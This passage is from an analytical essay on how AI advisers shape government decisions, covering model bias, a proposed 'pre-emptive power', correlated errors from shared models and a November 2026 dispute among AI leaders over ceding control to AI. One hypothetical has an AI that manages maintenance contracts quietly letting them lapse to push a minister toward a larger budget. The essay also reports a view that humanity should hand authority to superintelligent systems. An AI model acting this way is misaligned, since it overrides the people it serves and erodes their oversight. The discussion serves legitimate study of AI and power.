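When a leader types the question personally, as Kristersson seems to do, there is no such official. A minister who asks the AI for the best case for 60 will get one, and she will mostly be using the AI to persuade herself.

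If a lean comes from the mass of text companies train their models on, plausibly nobody holds the power. Chupilkin suggests similar training data as one explanation for the pattern and instructions built into the models as another. If nobody chose the lean or knew of it, the minister is in the same position as one whose whole ministry measures success by the number of households protected. But a company or ministry that has measured the lean and decided to leave it alone has chosen it.

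A ministry can investigate this by changing one thing at a time. For example, two officials could each write instructions for the same two companies' models, producing four versions that all work from the same flood surveys.

| | Official A's instructions | Official B's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Company X's model | 60 | 42 |
| Company Y's model | 58 | 40 |

Changing which official gives the instructions moves the recommendation by 18 points, while changing which company supplies the model moves it by only 2. If the minister usually signs what she gets, the official has most of the power. If a team of human experts follows official B's instructions and recommends 30, the two models may share a bias of 10 points or more that comparing companies would not reveal, unless the human team is biased instead. A ministry could run this comparison in an afternoon.

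### A fourth face of power

Tumin and Edelmann (2025) propose a fourth face of power, which they call pre-emptive power. In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, they argue that theories of the first three faces assume decisions, agendas and wants develop at human speed. AI systems can forecast continuously, rank possible futures, put resources and defaults in place, and start prepared actions when certain conditions hold. As a result, many possibilities are already gone by the time a person makes a visible decision.

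Under their definition, influence becomes pre-emptive power only when a system can act on its forecasts, alone or in close coordination with people, so most advice doesn't qualify. They say that forecasts which "merely decorate a report" have limited power. The minister's chatbot therefore lacks pre-emptive power, but a government service that runs on autonomous AI could have it.

Their examples include software that labels patients as high-risk on a doctor's screen and software that ranks the cases in an investigator's queue. Both are forms of agenda setting. A case at the bottom of the queue may never reach a decision, which is what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a nondecision. Neither their theory nor Dahl's definition depends on how fast this happens.

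The ability to act adds something to the usual models of agenda setting because it lets an AI system change the fallback, which is what happens if the decision-maker rejects a proposal. Suppose an AI system that manages maintenance contracts forecasts that repairs to old walls are poor value and lets the contracts lapse. The minister is then worse off if she rejects the proposed budget, so she will accept a larger one. A scheming official could do the same with a few contracts, but an AI system could do it with thousands, a little every day, without anyone writing a memo that an investigator might later find.

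This seems better described as a stronger form of the second face than as a fourth one. Somebody also gave the system the right to let contracts lapse, so on that matter it has delegated formal authority and is no longer just an adviser. *AI Power at Tempo*, Tumin and Edelmann's follow-up from May 2026, puts more emphasis on what happens by default before any formal decision. Their most useful suggestion, from the earlier paper, is to look beyond who decided and find out who chose the system's objectives and data, who set the thresholds at which it acts, and who can override it.

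Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI affects which options seem available. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, which means knowingly making a big and often irreversible decision, and drifting into a future through inertia. By ranking paths and describing some as realistic, an AI can make a person feel that they have opted when they have drifted, even if the list of options is long. In one of Ji's examples, a student chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while the same technology is changing the junior jobs the student hopes to get.

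The idea that advisers shape preferences adds little to what agenda setting and framing already explain about a yearly flood budget. It adds more when the principal doesn't yet know what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal's minister already has an ideal budget of 50, but a new minister who asks an AI whether to relocate a town that floods every winter may have no ideal. If the answer compares the options by cost per household, she may come to see the problem that way. She may then never consider what it would mean to break up the town, and the AI would have set the agenda and shaped her preferences in the same act.

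Human advisers can do this too, and Ji supports the argument with examples, mostly about people's own careers and lives, rather than measurements. But Ji also considers people whom studies of advice tend to overlook, such as the residents of the town, who have even less chance than the minister to question how the AI described their future. Most research on human oversight of AI concerns the judge or doctor who uses the system.

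### When everyone asks the same adviser

Ministers in different countries have always had different staffs, but if they all consult the same few models, their mistakes will tend to coincide. Suppose 100 governments each face a yes-or-no question, and each has an adviser who is wrong 10% of the time. With separate advisers whose errors are unrelated, about ten governments get bad advice, and the different answers given to the other ninety can alert them to the mistake. If all 100 share one adviser that gives them the same answer, there is a 10% chance that they all get bad advice. The average number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but when the shared adviser is wrong, no government has better advice for the others to learn from.

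A second opinion also becomes less valuable. Suppose the minister asks two advisers, each right 90% of the time, and they agree.

| How the two advisers' errors are related | Chance that they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.2% |
| The second repeats the first's answer half the time, and is otherwise independent | 6.0% |
| Identical | 10% |

If a leader's advisers are identical, their agreement gives her no new information, though it may well make her more confident. Kristersson's habit of asking for the opposite view could help by turning up an option that the first answer left out. But if he asks the same model, both answers come from the same training.

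Chupilkin's results give some idea of how similar the models are. He repeated the test of a spending package on four more models, for a total of five from three companies. Unemployment had the largest effect on all five models' ratings, and growth and inflation had the smallest, but the average rating varied from 49 to 64 between models. Two models could therefore disagree about whether to adopt a package while agreeing about which of its effects matter most. The results are evidence that the models share priorities, but only indirect evidence that they make the same factual mistakes.

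Checking one model with another has the same weakness. Lucau and Voicu used a language model to judge their Romanian answers, and they note that such a judge may miss the most widespread failures if it learned from similar data.

Shared framings may be harder to detect than shared errors. If similar models write every ministry's papers, and none of the papers mentions relocating a town, an investigator who compares ministries will find nothing unusual. The UAE's plan raises this problem inside a single government, because the Cabinet and the boards of state-owned companies would take advice from the same system. A board's proposal and the Cabinet's review of it could then omit the same options.

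A shared adviser also gives more power to anyone who can change it. An official who rewrites one ministry's instructions affects only that ministry, while a company that adjusts a widely used model may shift advice in many countries on the same day. The shift in each country could be too small for its government to notice.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much control people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. Supporters of this view argue that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational once AI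 can prevent disasters better than any person.

Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

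Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He also said the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a specific task from start to finish (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report.

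His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman sided with him, reports Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

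The distinction between governing and completing a task works well for a car, because the passenger has already chosen the destination, but it works less well for advice. An AI could complete tasks such as forecasting floods, costing schemes and drawing up a list of budgets from beginning to end. The minister would still govern in the sense that only she could sign a budget, but she might be able to choose only from the AI's list. In a 2024 essay, Amodei himself described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That task would involve a lot of governing, even if the AI's judgments ultimately came from human values.

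Wang's and Altman's statements leave out advice too. A "handover" suggests a moment when people give up the right to decide, but they can keep that right and still lose real authority. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, comes closer to the problem. His biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Leaders would then keep their formal powers but be unable to tell good advice from bad.

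Amodei does want limits on one kind of task, which is AI building successive generations of AI. He said that with too little supervision, AI's abilities could grow faster than people can control them or adapt. Anthropic estimated that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's research and development in August, so how well this limit works depends on how much of that work staff check.
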